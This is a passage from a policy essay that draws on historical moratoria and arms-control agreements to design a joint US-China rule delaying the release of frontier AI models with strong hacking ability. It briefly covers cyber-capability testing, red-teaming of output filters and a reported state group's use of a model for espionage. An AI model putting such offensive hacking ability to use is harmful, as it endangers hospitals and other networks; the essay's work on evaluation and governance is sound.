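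The restriction on human germline editing is the closest parallel in biology to holding back a release, because laboratories could develop the technique as fast as they liked while clinics were not supposed to use it. The organisers said clinical use would be irresponsible until the safety questions had been settled and society broadly agreed that a particular use was appropriate. Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* quotes their conclusion that no proposed use met these conditions. They did not say who would decide when a use met them, and no test can show that society broadly agrees.

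In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The announcement came on the eve of a second summit on human genome editing, in Hong Kong, whose organisers condemned the experiment. A third edited child was born the following year. Restraint by other laboratories did not prevent these births. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans but had not alerted the authorities.

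Chinese investigators concluded that He had forged ethics documents and evaded supervision, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003, but only in guidelines that carried no real penalty. In 2021 it made implanting an edited human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. No further birth of an edited child has been confirmed.

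A norm endorsed by the academies of both countries lasted three years before somebody broke it, and it became much firmer once a government backed it with a prison sentence. The breach was easy to discover because He Jiankui wanted to be famous for it. A company that secretly served a withheld model to a few customers would not want publicity, so its breach would be harder to discover.

### Mirror life

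Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses only one form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and few natural predators could digest it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and dozens of co-authors (2024) called on scientists not to create one.

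Some of the scientists who oppose making mirror cells had once hoped to build one. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the accompanying technical report was co-written by recipients of a $3 million grant, which the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had wanted to help create mirrored life, were among those who changed their minds. The group would still allow scientists to make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

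The authors thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so this restraint is still untested, and they had time to persuade others before anyone had a product to protect. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* describes a later appeal signed by researchers, funders and policymakers, but argues that such promises are unlikely to last and that "scientific self-restraint is not enough". Once the technology works, it is hard to see what would stop a determined person from using it, so the article calls for laws and funding rules to be in place before then.

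### Facial recognition sales to police

The pauses described so far all concerned research or medicine, but in June 2020 three companies stopped selling a finished product, facial recognition software. Protests against police violence had spread across the United States after an officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and researchers had found that some such programs made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people.

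In a letter about police reform, IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition (IBM, 2020). Two days later, Amazon announced its own pause in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, hoping that a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Microsoft followed the next day and, according to Smart Cities Dive, said it would wait as long as it took to get a law. There is no sign that the companies agreed to stop together. The same protests put pressure on all three, and once one had stopped, the others would have looked worse by continuing.

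Their competitors kept selling, so police could get the same service elsewhere. For *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020), CNN contacted several specialist suppliers, including Clearview AI and Germany's Cognitec, which said they would carry on. More than 80 vendors offered such technology. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN that the three companies weren't significant sellers to police, whereas for the specialists this business was "their bread and butter". Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* reports Clearview's claim that police searches with its product doubled within a year to two million. Nobody can say how many of those searches would have gone to Amazon, but the halts didn't stop the market from growing.

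Two of the halts have lasted, at least formally. Amazon extended its own until further notice in 2021, according to *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (Inquirer, 2021), and Microsoft still had a ban on use by American state and local police in 2023. The law the companies were waiting for never came. In September 2026, members of Congress again proposed a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress for biometric systems, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026).

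The exact wording of the promises mattered. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a system that would eventually match photographs of suspects against a police database. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* points out that three years earlier IBM had described this kind of matching as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance. IBM replied that the system wasn't "general purpose" and couldn't search for faces in a crowd. Amazon's promise was also narrow. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reports that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find weapons, nudity and "other identifying information" in images. Amazon said this was consistent with its moratorium, which covers only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations.

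Amazon also can't be sure that its customers obey its moratorium. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in Missouri after police identified him by running a blurry picture of a masked man through a facial recognition system. He says in a lawsuit that the system used Rekognition. The search took place after the moratorium began, so if he is right, it may have broken Amazon's terms. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* quotes Amazon as saying that it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement and so doesn't know exactly what the police did. AI developers that log requests can better enforce a restriction on use, though logging reduces their customers' privacy.

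### How closely frontier AI resembles these cases

The table compares the cases on the points that seem most likely to decide whether a pause holds.

| Case | How long it held | Competitors | Money at stake | Who could punish a breach | Can the result spread or be copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 7 months | Several laboratories | Little at first, a new industry within two years | Funders and journals | Yes, bacteria multiply |
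| H5N1 research, 2012 | 1 year | A few dozen researchers | Research grants | Funders and journals | Yes, by infection or from published methods |
| US funding pause, 2014 | 3 years | About 20 projects | Research grants | The funder | Yes, as above |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | 3 years until the first known breach | Any well-equipped fertility clinic | A possible fertility business | Courts and medical regulators | The method can |
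| Mirror life, 2024 | Nearly 2 years so far | A few laboratories | Little so far | Funders and journals | Yes, bacteria multiply |
| Facial recognition, 2020 | Over 6 years at Amazon | More than 80 vendors | Little for the three that stopped, a lot for others | Nobody | Rivals already had their own |
| Frontier AI releases | Not yet tried jointly | A handful of companies in each country | Billions of dollars | Governments, in part | Open weights can, and hosted models partly, through distillation |

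Having few competitors makes a pause easier to keep in AI than in gene editing or facial recognition. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, because it takes enormous computing power, whereas He Jiankui needed little more than a laboratory and a willing clinic. Members of a small group can also notice more easily when one of them breaks the agreement. The facial recognition halts failed to limit police use largely because so many other suppliers remained.

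The biggest difference between these pauses and one in AI is money. The grant for mirror cells was $3 million, while OpenAI is valued at a trillion dollars. A biologist who defers an experiment keeps her salary and can do a different one, but a company that withholds its best model still has to pay for the chips used to train it. AI also moves faster. If the four main American developers kept launching large models at the past year's rate, a pause as long as the one in 1974 would span about 26 launches.

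Funders and journals could enforce pauses in biology, but AI has no equivalent. A biologist who ignored a pause risked losing grants and having the paper rejected. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want the product sooner, and they don't need a journal's approval to release a model. Governments can provide some of the missing enforcement, as China did by imprisoning He Jiankui and the United States did by cutting off grants. These penalties are therefore more useful precedents for a release rule than open letters are.

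In every biological case, the risk that a product will copy itself or be copied is a strong reason to wait. In AI, this reason applies most strongly to open weights, because releasing them early would be as irreversible as a bacterium's escape or the publication of the H5N1 papers.

### Whether waiting was cheap

A sceptic could say that these pauses worked only because little was lost by waiting. The recombinant DNA pause covered only two types of experiment, and everyone waited together, so nobody fell behind. Mirror bacteria don't exist, and police contracts were a tiny part of Amazon's business. In the terms of the earlier games, the gain from going ahead alone was so small that waiting was the better choice as long as others waited too. The gain from launching a frontier model first is much larger.

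But the sacrifices looked large at the time. Berg's committee expected to lose good experiments, and many of their colleagues protested. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the two universities that shared the rights eventually earned about $255 million from licences. Flu researchers believed that their experiments would help to spot dangerous strains before they caused a pandemic. If they were right, a year's delay could have led to more deaths. Adamala and Kay gave up a goal they had cared about.

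The reply shows that people will sometimes give up scientific prizes, but it is weaker evidence that they will give up revenue. Facial recognition, the only case here with an established commercial market, supports the sceptic. The companies that stopped selling it had other businesses, and the specialists that CNN contacted kept selling. By that comparison, Google and Meta, which make most of their money from advertising, can delay a model more easily than OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling them. Anthropic did wait nine weeks with Mythos, so this dependence doesn't rule out a short delay. But it suggests that AI specialists would need either a rule that binds their rivals or a delay short enough to preserve most of their sales.

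In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet version of the internet. He thinks we underestimate how often this happens, because weapons that were built are much better known than those that weren't, and because we tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. His working list has about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more analysis.

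The list doesn't show how likely restraint is, because it has no matching count of the technologies that competitors rushed to build. It also includes cases with very different causes, some of which don't involve restraint. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills. Other projects ended because of bureaucratic quarrels or because they cost too much. Maas himself finds that worries about risk, treaties or public opinion were the real reason in only a few cases.

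He is cautious about AI too. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it earned any money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges these features to be weaker or missing in AI, where companies can sell each new model as soon as it is finished. That is a serious obstacle to giving up a line of development permanently, the kind of restraint he mainly has in mind. A 90-day waiting period is a much smaller sacrifice, because the company can still sell the same model afterward.

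## Restraint between rival states in other technologies

A biologist who breaks a moratorium can lose her funding, but nobody has that kind of power over the United States or China. Hostile governments have still limited a few technologies that each side valued. Most of these limits covered testing, use or sale, and left both sides free to keep developing the technology. Only the biological weapons treaty also banned that work, and it is the one that a signatory broke on a huge scale.

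### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Wind carried the fallout across borders. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites an American study that tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

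At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, which put pressure on the United States to respond. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether secret tests could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

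All three countries hurried through some last tests in September and October, before talks on a permanent ban began. A joint delay in AI releases could cause a similar rush of launches, unless it took effect on the day the governments announced it.

The moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It had no treaty and no inspectors. There is no good evidence that any of the three countries secretly set off a nuclear explosion during that time. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960.

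Negotiators couldn't agree on how to check compliance with a permanent test ban. From far away, a small underground test can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections and the United States wanted 20. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. By February 1963, the Americans had come down to seven and the Soviets were again hinting at two or three.

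The American figure of 20 visits a year was meant to cover a fifth of the unexplained tremors, which implies about 100 a year. If five of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors picked sites at random, they would have caught at least one test 68% of the time with 20 visits, 31% with seven and 14% with three. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites. Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five visits if the Soviets agreed on how inspectors would carry them out.

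The two sides came closest in the spring of 1960, when they agreed on the outline of a ban on all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which would be under a moratorium. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a deal at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

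Military leaders in both countries wanted to resume nuclear testing. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says that whether to do so dominated American discussions of arms control when Kennedy took office in 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resumed testing first, on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

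Their laboratories had kept designing weapons during the moratorium, so both had plenty to test when it ended. A moratorium on AI releases could end the same way. If companies kept developing models for a year without releasing any, a crisis over Taiwan could lead them to release a year's worth of models in a few weeks. A fixed 90-day waiting period for each model would avoid most of this danger, because each model would come out when its own wait ended and no large backlog would build up.

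### The 1963 treaty

*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, from the Arms Control Association, says that in September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had tried to get around the dispute over inspections by proposing to ban only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect without sending inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, refused. Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had made both sides more interested in an agreement, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy that June helped restart the talks.

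In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in any of these places again. The treaty also forbids underground tests that spread radioactive material across a border. Their underground tests occasionally did this, but neither country treated it as a reason to withdraw.

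The treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that included further testing, and Burr and Montford write that it contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine. They say it succeeded as a public health measure but fell short of the comprehensive ban that many people had wanted.

The 1963 treaty is the closest precedent for a rule on AI releases. It banned the part of the activity that harmed outsiders and that rivals could easily see, and it left each side free to continue in private. This precedent should encourage people who want hospitals to have three months to patch their software, but it will disappoint those who want to slow the development of AI, as the treaty disappointed supporters of a comprehensive ban in 1963.

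The comparison with the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is weaker for open weights, because a single early release of a dangerous model's weights could do most of the damage at once. One forbidden test would have added a little to the world's fallout, and the other side could have responded before many more took place.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, whatever other countries did. The United States lost little by this. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were of limited use to its army because they act slowly and can infect the wrong people. They were also cheap, so they could have let poorer countries kill on a scale otherwise possible only for nuclear powers.

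The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended this restraint to every country that joined. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but allows work for peaceful and protective purposes. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug business. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were hiding their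 programme better.

In the spring of 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted that the weapons programme had existed.

Outsiders found it hard to detect such cheating because a factory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and might expose the secrets of honest drug companies. AI developers could raise the same objections to inspections of their training runs.

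A rule on releases is easier to check because nobody has to prove what a laboratory is for. But such a rule does not cover harm that occurs before release. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from a facility that had not used its product on anyone, much as the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had not released.

Nixon's example is also a warning about unilateral restraint. The United States did stop, but it had no way to convince a suspicious rival that it had. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country waits only if it thinks its rival is probably waiting too, and Alibek's colleagues thought the Americans were still going ahead. That belief may not have been the main reason for the Soviet programme, since a government that wanted the weapons had good reason to say the Americans were lying.

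### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the issue for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments paid little attention because they thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts on how the weapons worked and what they did to their victims. A portable laser could permanently blind a soldier from hundreds of metres away.

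By 1995 two such weapons were close to sale or large-scale production. Norinco, a Chinese state company, was advertising a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair and promised in its sales leaflet that the device would injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to disable optical equipment but could blind people up to a kilometre away. These products convinced doubtful governments that the weapons were real and likely to spread.

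In January 1995 the United States was the only country at a preparatory meeting to oppose any new treaty on blinding laser weapons. Its Defense Department changed its policy that September, after a campaign by the ICRC and Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress. China hadn't taken a position before the final conference, but then agreed to negotiate. The US Army stopped its laser programme on 5 October, and the conference adopted the ban on 13 October. The Chinese arms maker Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser from the market.

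The protocol forbids countries to use lasers designed to blind people permanently or to transfer them to anyone else. Ten countries wanted to ban production too, but four objected that such a ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it, so the protocol left production out. According to *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), no earlier agreement had banned both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

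A narrow ban can push rivals towards whatever remains legal. The protocol doesn't cover lasers that dazzle people temporarily. China has pointed these at American and Australian aircraft since at least 2018, according to SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook*. In February 2023, the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some Filipino sailors (Gomez, 2023, *Philippines accuses China of using military-grade laser against coast guard vessel*). A release rule that covered only models able to take over a network without help might encourage companies to release models that need a little human guidance.

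Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* credits the ban on blinding lasers with helping to ensure that they have never been produced or used in armed conflict. This overstates the success, given that Norinco had one for sale, and Doswald-Beck notes that British warships carried one in the early 1980s. Human Rights Watch also concedes that these weapons wouldn't have transformed warfare. The great powers gave up something fairly minor and kept the lasers they cared about most, which measure distances and guide bombs.

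### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

By the early 2010s American officials were accusing China of using hackers to steal business secrets for its companies. They distinguished this from spying for national security, which both governments do. In 2014 the Justice Department charged members of the Chinese military with economic espionage, and in 2015 Barack Obama threatened sanctions shortly before Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington.

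At their meeting that September, the two leaders agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete, and that they would help each other investigate cybercrime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* also mentions two working groups and a hotline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, China appeared to accept for the first time the distinction between hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security.

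The Los Angeles Times (2015) noted that the understanding didn't cover the theft of national security information, such as the personnel records of tens of millions of American federal employees that officials suspected China of stealing. American officials admitted that they might steal similar records themselves. The understanding also depended on intent. The official text, reproduced in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), forbids theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. An outsider can sometimes tell that a hacker copied the plans for a jet engine, but not whether an air force or an aircraft maker wanted them.

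Hacking of American companies did fall. The security firm FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of being in China or working for it, and counted more than 60 intrusions in February 2013 but a handful in April 2016 (China Digital Times, 2016). The decline began well before the two leaders met, however. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* dates it from mid-2014, and The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* puts the number of operations at just over 30 by early 2015 and around two dozen before the agreement. The understanding can therefore explain at most the last part of the fall. SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report* says FireEye partly credited changes in Chinese policy.

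FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so its count would also have fallen if hackers had become more careful. Some groups shifted their attention to Taiwan, India and Japan. In the year after the agreement, 13 suspected Chinese groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, though a break-in doesn't prove that they stole anything for commercial use.

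The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" after the agreement but that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of it, according to Firstpost's *US accuses China of violating an anti-cyber espionage bilateral agreement*. A month later the United States charged two alleged members of a Chinese hacking group with stealing secrets from companies in a dozen countries. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing may have felt it had less to lose by annoying Washington.

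The understanding did help to spread a norm, though countries can go on endorsing a norm long after one of them has stopped following it. China made a similar agreement with Britain, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*, and in November 2015 G20 leaders endorsed the same principle. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, still saw the summit as the foundation of an international norm against this kind of theft.

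A release rule should avoid the mistake in the 2015 text, which made a violation depend on motive. A promise not to release models "for malicious purposes" would repeat that mistake. The rule could instead require any model above a given test score to wait 90 days before release, whatever anyone's motives.

### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

States have also helped their rivals handle a dangerous technology more safely. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began to install PALs in the early 1960s and let the Soviet Union know roughly how they worked. It wanted the Soviets to have them too, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without permission could have started a war that neither government wanted.

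The United States didn't do the same for China, although RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) judges that circumstances tended to favour doing so. RAND attributes the difference partly to earlier contact. American and Soviet specialists had a history of dealing with each other when the subject of PALs came up, unlike American and Chinese specialists. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a formal exchange programme only in the mid-1990s, and it ended a few years later, when a congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

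Two countries can share safety technology even when one is far ahead of the other. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when the United States and China began working together on nuclear science, power and safety, the United States was the leader and China was a latecomer in all three, yet both were eager to cooperate. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, took part in much of this work.

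These relationships can be easier to lose than to build. According to NTI (2026), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation in this area. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

Some safety help also makes the recipient more dangerous. American officials refused to share permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with Pakistan because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to launch. Stafford and colleagues found the same effect in their model of a race. RAND sees a similar problem in AI. For example, a test of a model's hacking ability could also help train a model to hack.

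A joint release rule needs both countries to measure hacking ability in roughly the same way. But if Washington shared its classified benchmark, Chinese developers might use it to make their models better at hacking. RAND considers it safer to discuss topics such as risk management, incident reporting and the level of ability that should cause concern. The two countries could agree on which abilities make a model dangerous, such as taking over a simulated company network, and each could then build its own secret tests for them.

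### When the limits held

The table compares the five agreements on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| Limit | Could outsiders see a breach? | What governments gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | In the air yes, underground not always | Any new tests, which both militaries wanted | Ended openly after almost three years |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Little, since they could test underground | Held between the signatories that negotiated it |
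| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Rarely | Little in American eyes, a lot in Soviet ones | Broken in secret for about 20 years |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Sales and use often, production rarely | A minor weapon | Two programmes near production stopped |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Sometimes, after months of investigation | Valuable business secrets | Fewer intrusions, then more |

Limits between rival states held best when they covered things outsiders could see. A public launch of an AI model is even easier to spot than an atmospheric nuclear test, but a model that a company quietly supplies to its own government is easier to hide, as was Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program. A rule that covered only public launches would therefore be much more credible than one that also tried to stop every private use.

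It also mattered how little each side gave up, and whether both sides thought it was little. The Americans thought that biological weapons had little military value, and seem to have assumed too easily that the Soviets agreed. Delaying the public release of AI has very little effect on armies but can cost companies a lot of money. The 2015 understanding is the only one of the five in which a government agreed to give up mainly commercial gains, and it lasted about three years at most. A 90-day wait is a smaller sacrifice because it is temporary, whereas the 2015 understanding meant giving up stolen business secrets permanently.

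In all of these cases, at least one government had reasons of its own to hold back. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States would be in more danger without a test ban than with one, even if the Soviets cheated a little. Similar reasoning made it easy for the United States and China to affirm human control over nuclear decisions in 2024. In 2015, by contrast, China's most obvious reason was the threat of sanctions, which could restrain it only while the threat lasted.

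Earlier contact between experts helped with both PALs and the test ban. For the test ban, scientists in Geneva had worked out what each side could detect before the politicians began to bargain. This contact wasn't enough by itself, and the Soviets walked out of the test-ban talks in January 1962, after 353 meetings with American and British negotiators.

The table covers only five cases, and in all of them the rivals agreed on something. Governments have developed many more weapons without any agreement, so the table is some evidence of which kinds of limit last, but not of how often rivals will accept one.

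### Whether rivals must be equal first

The China Books Review takes two positions that are in tension in *Before parity*, its essay on Mythos. It expects that, if nuclear history is any guide, the two countries can't have a credible conversation about controlling AI until China's capabilities are comparable to those of the United States. But it also wants Washington to use the "narrow window" before then to establish norms, on the assumption that China will catch up.

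The argument for waiting until parity is that a weaker country won't accept rules that keep it weak, and won't let inspectors find out how weak it is. Khrushchev's memoirs support the point about inspectors. He wrote that if he had let them in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." According to the JFK Library, the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver.

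Kennedy wanted a test ban partly to stop China from getting nuclear weapons, and his advisers considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if China refused to stop. Chinese leaders understood that the 1963 treaty was aimed at them. They refused to sign it and exploded their first bomb in October 1964. Khrushchev had told the Americans that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. He was partly right, but China didn't hold its last atmospheric test until 1980 or sign a comprehensive test ban until 1996.

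But in both of those years, China's arsenal was still a small fraction of the American one. China seems to have needed enough weapons to feel secure, and enough tests to trust them. When the Soviet Union signed the 1963 treaty, the United States had more than six times as many warheads, by later estimates. The Soviets could accept the treaty because it let them keep testing underground and required no inspectors. The other cases don't fit a strict requirement of parity either. China was well behind the United States in overall military power when it accepted the laser ban, and a state didn't need parity to benefit from PALs.

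The record suggests that a weaker rival rejects limits that would keep it behind. It would therefore be very hard to persuade China to accept a cap on how capable anyone's models may become while American models are about six months ahead. A waiting period before release would be easier for China to accept, because Chinese companies could keep catching up in private. China could still reasonably ask for early access for its defenders in return.

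The leader has the strongest case for acting first when its lead will be short anyway. At the ICRC's 1991 meeting, experts argued that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. Anthropic expects many rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months of its announcement, so American officials have a much shorter monopoly to protect.

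The leader's proposal still has to look like a rule for both sides. The China Books Review would link deeper cooperation to measurable changes in China's use of cyberweapons. The demand is understandable, since in November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models for espionage. But it could prevent a modest agreement by tying it to a much harder one. In 1963 the Soviets wanted to attach a non-aggression pact to the test ban, but the American and British negotiators, W. Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, politely kept the talks on testing.

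Waiting for parity would be riskier with AI than it was with nuclear tests. Each side could keep control of its bombs until it was ready to negotiate, but by the time Chinese developers match the best American models, one of those developers may already have published its model's weights.

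## What a joint release rule would contain, and how it could be checked

A usable joint release rule needs a capability threshold, someone to run the tests, a waiting period, a plan for defenders, terms for open weights, a short list of exceptions and an agreed response to a breach. Most public proposals cover only a few of these. If the United States and China promised only to hold back dangerous models, each would decide for itself which models were dangerous and how long to wait.

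### The threshold and the tests

As written, the China Books Review's defensive catch-up period wouldn't bind a second company whose model only matched the first company's. A rule triggered by a fixed level of ability, such as taking over a simulated corporate network in 30% of attempts, would cover both companies.

The testers also need to run enough attempts that luck is unlikely to decide the result. If a model gets ten attempts and the threshold is three successes, a model with a true success rate of 20% would reach the threshold 32% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would miss it 17% of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30 successes, either result would happen less than 2% of the time. AISI gave Mythos Preview only ten attempts at each of its ranges.

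MacCarthy would test models for three dangers: cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control. A first rule could reasonably cover only cyberattacks, because testers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than the other two dangers, and a 90-day wait protects more against cyberattacks than against bioweapons.

Developers have an interest in not finding dangerous abilities in their own models, and neither government would hand an unreleased model to the other. MacCarthy wants a neutral technical body to write the standards and authorised auditors to do the testing. If the two governments couldn't agree on such a body, each could test its own companies' models. They could check whether their tests were equally strict by running them on the same open-weight models, which anyone can download. They could then compare which models crossed the threshold, without showing each other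 their test questions.

### The wait, the defenders and the exceptions

The waiting period should start on the day defenders get access, so it shouldn't count the 30 days of American government review that can come first. It should end automatically after 90 days, because otherwise either government could use it to block a company indefinitely.

Helping each other's defenders may be one of the easier parts to negotiate. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked two small groups of experts to rate 12 possible topics for talks between the governments. Seven former American officials who had taken part in such talks gave only two topics a better than 50% chance of progress: using new models to fix flaws in open-source software, and nuclear risk. This is a very small sample drawn from Kimmel's own contacts, but the officials had seen many such talks fail.

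Letting Chinese companies use an American model themselves would be much harder. The industry analyst Paul Triolo calls this "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, would leave it off the agenda. American defenders could instead report flaws in software that both countries use, as Glasswing's members already do, but this would not cover programs that Chinese companies write for themselves.

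MacCarthy and Schonander also warn that Beijing would see pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. A delay would be easier for China to accept than a ban, especially if it applied to Meta as well as Moonshot. For example, a company could sell hosted access after 90 days and publish the weights after 180. MacCarthy suggests enforcing such terms inside the United States by barring cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that have not passed American safety tests. This would stop many casual downloads, though a determined user could get the weights elsewhere.

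The most valuable exception would let a company sell a filtered version early if testers had tried hard to get past the filters and failed. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to limit a weapon also worry about losing something useful. Filtered access would ease that worry.

Both governments would surely also want to use their own companies' models before release. The rule should probably permit this, since neither could reliably detect the other's use and a ban would leave each suspecting the other of cheating.

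### What happens after a breach

If a company breaks the rule without its government's approval, the government should have a short time, perhaps a week, to take the model off the market and fine the company. If it doesn't, the other country's companies could release any model of similar ability. That threat would be credible because those companies would have little reason left to wait.

Officials would need to talk during that week. The two governments have agreed to set up a direct channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line and the Chinese military didn't connect the call. The deadline should therefore stay in force even if one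 side doesn't answer.

Officials could also misread an accident. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports a Chinese expert's warning that one country could take a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If thieves published a company's weights, the other side might suspect the company of releasing them on purpose. A week would give the company time to show evidence of the theft.

### One model from test to release

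Suppose an American company's new model takes over the simulated network in 41 of 100 attempts. The rule has a threshold of 30 successes, a 90-day wait for hosted access and a 180-day wait for open weights. As in the earlier example, 1,000 hospitals run a vulnerable system, and every 30 days half of those still exposed patch it. A Chinese company's model crosses the threshold 40 days into the American company's wait.

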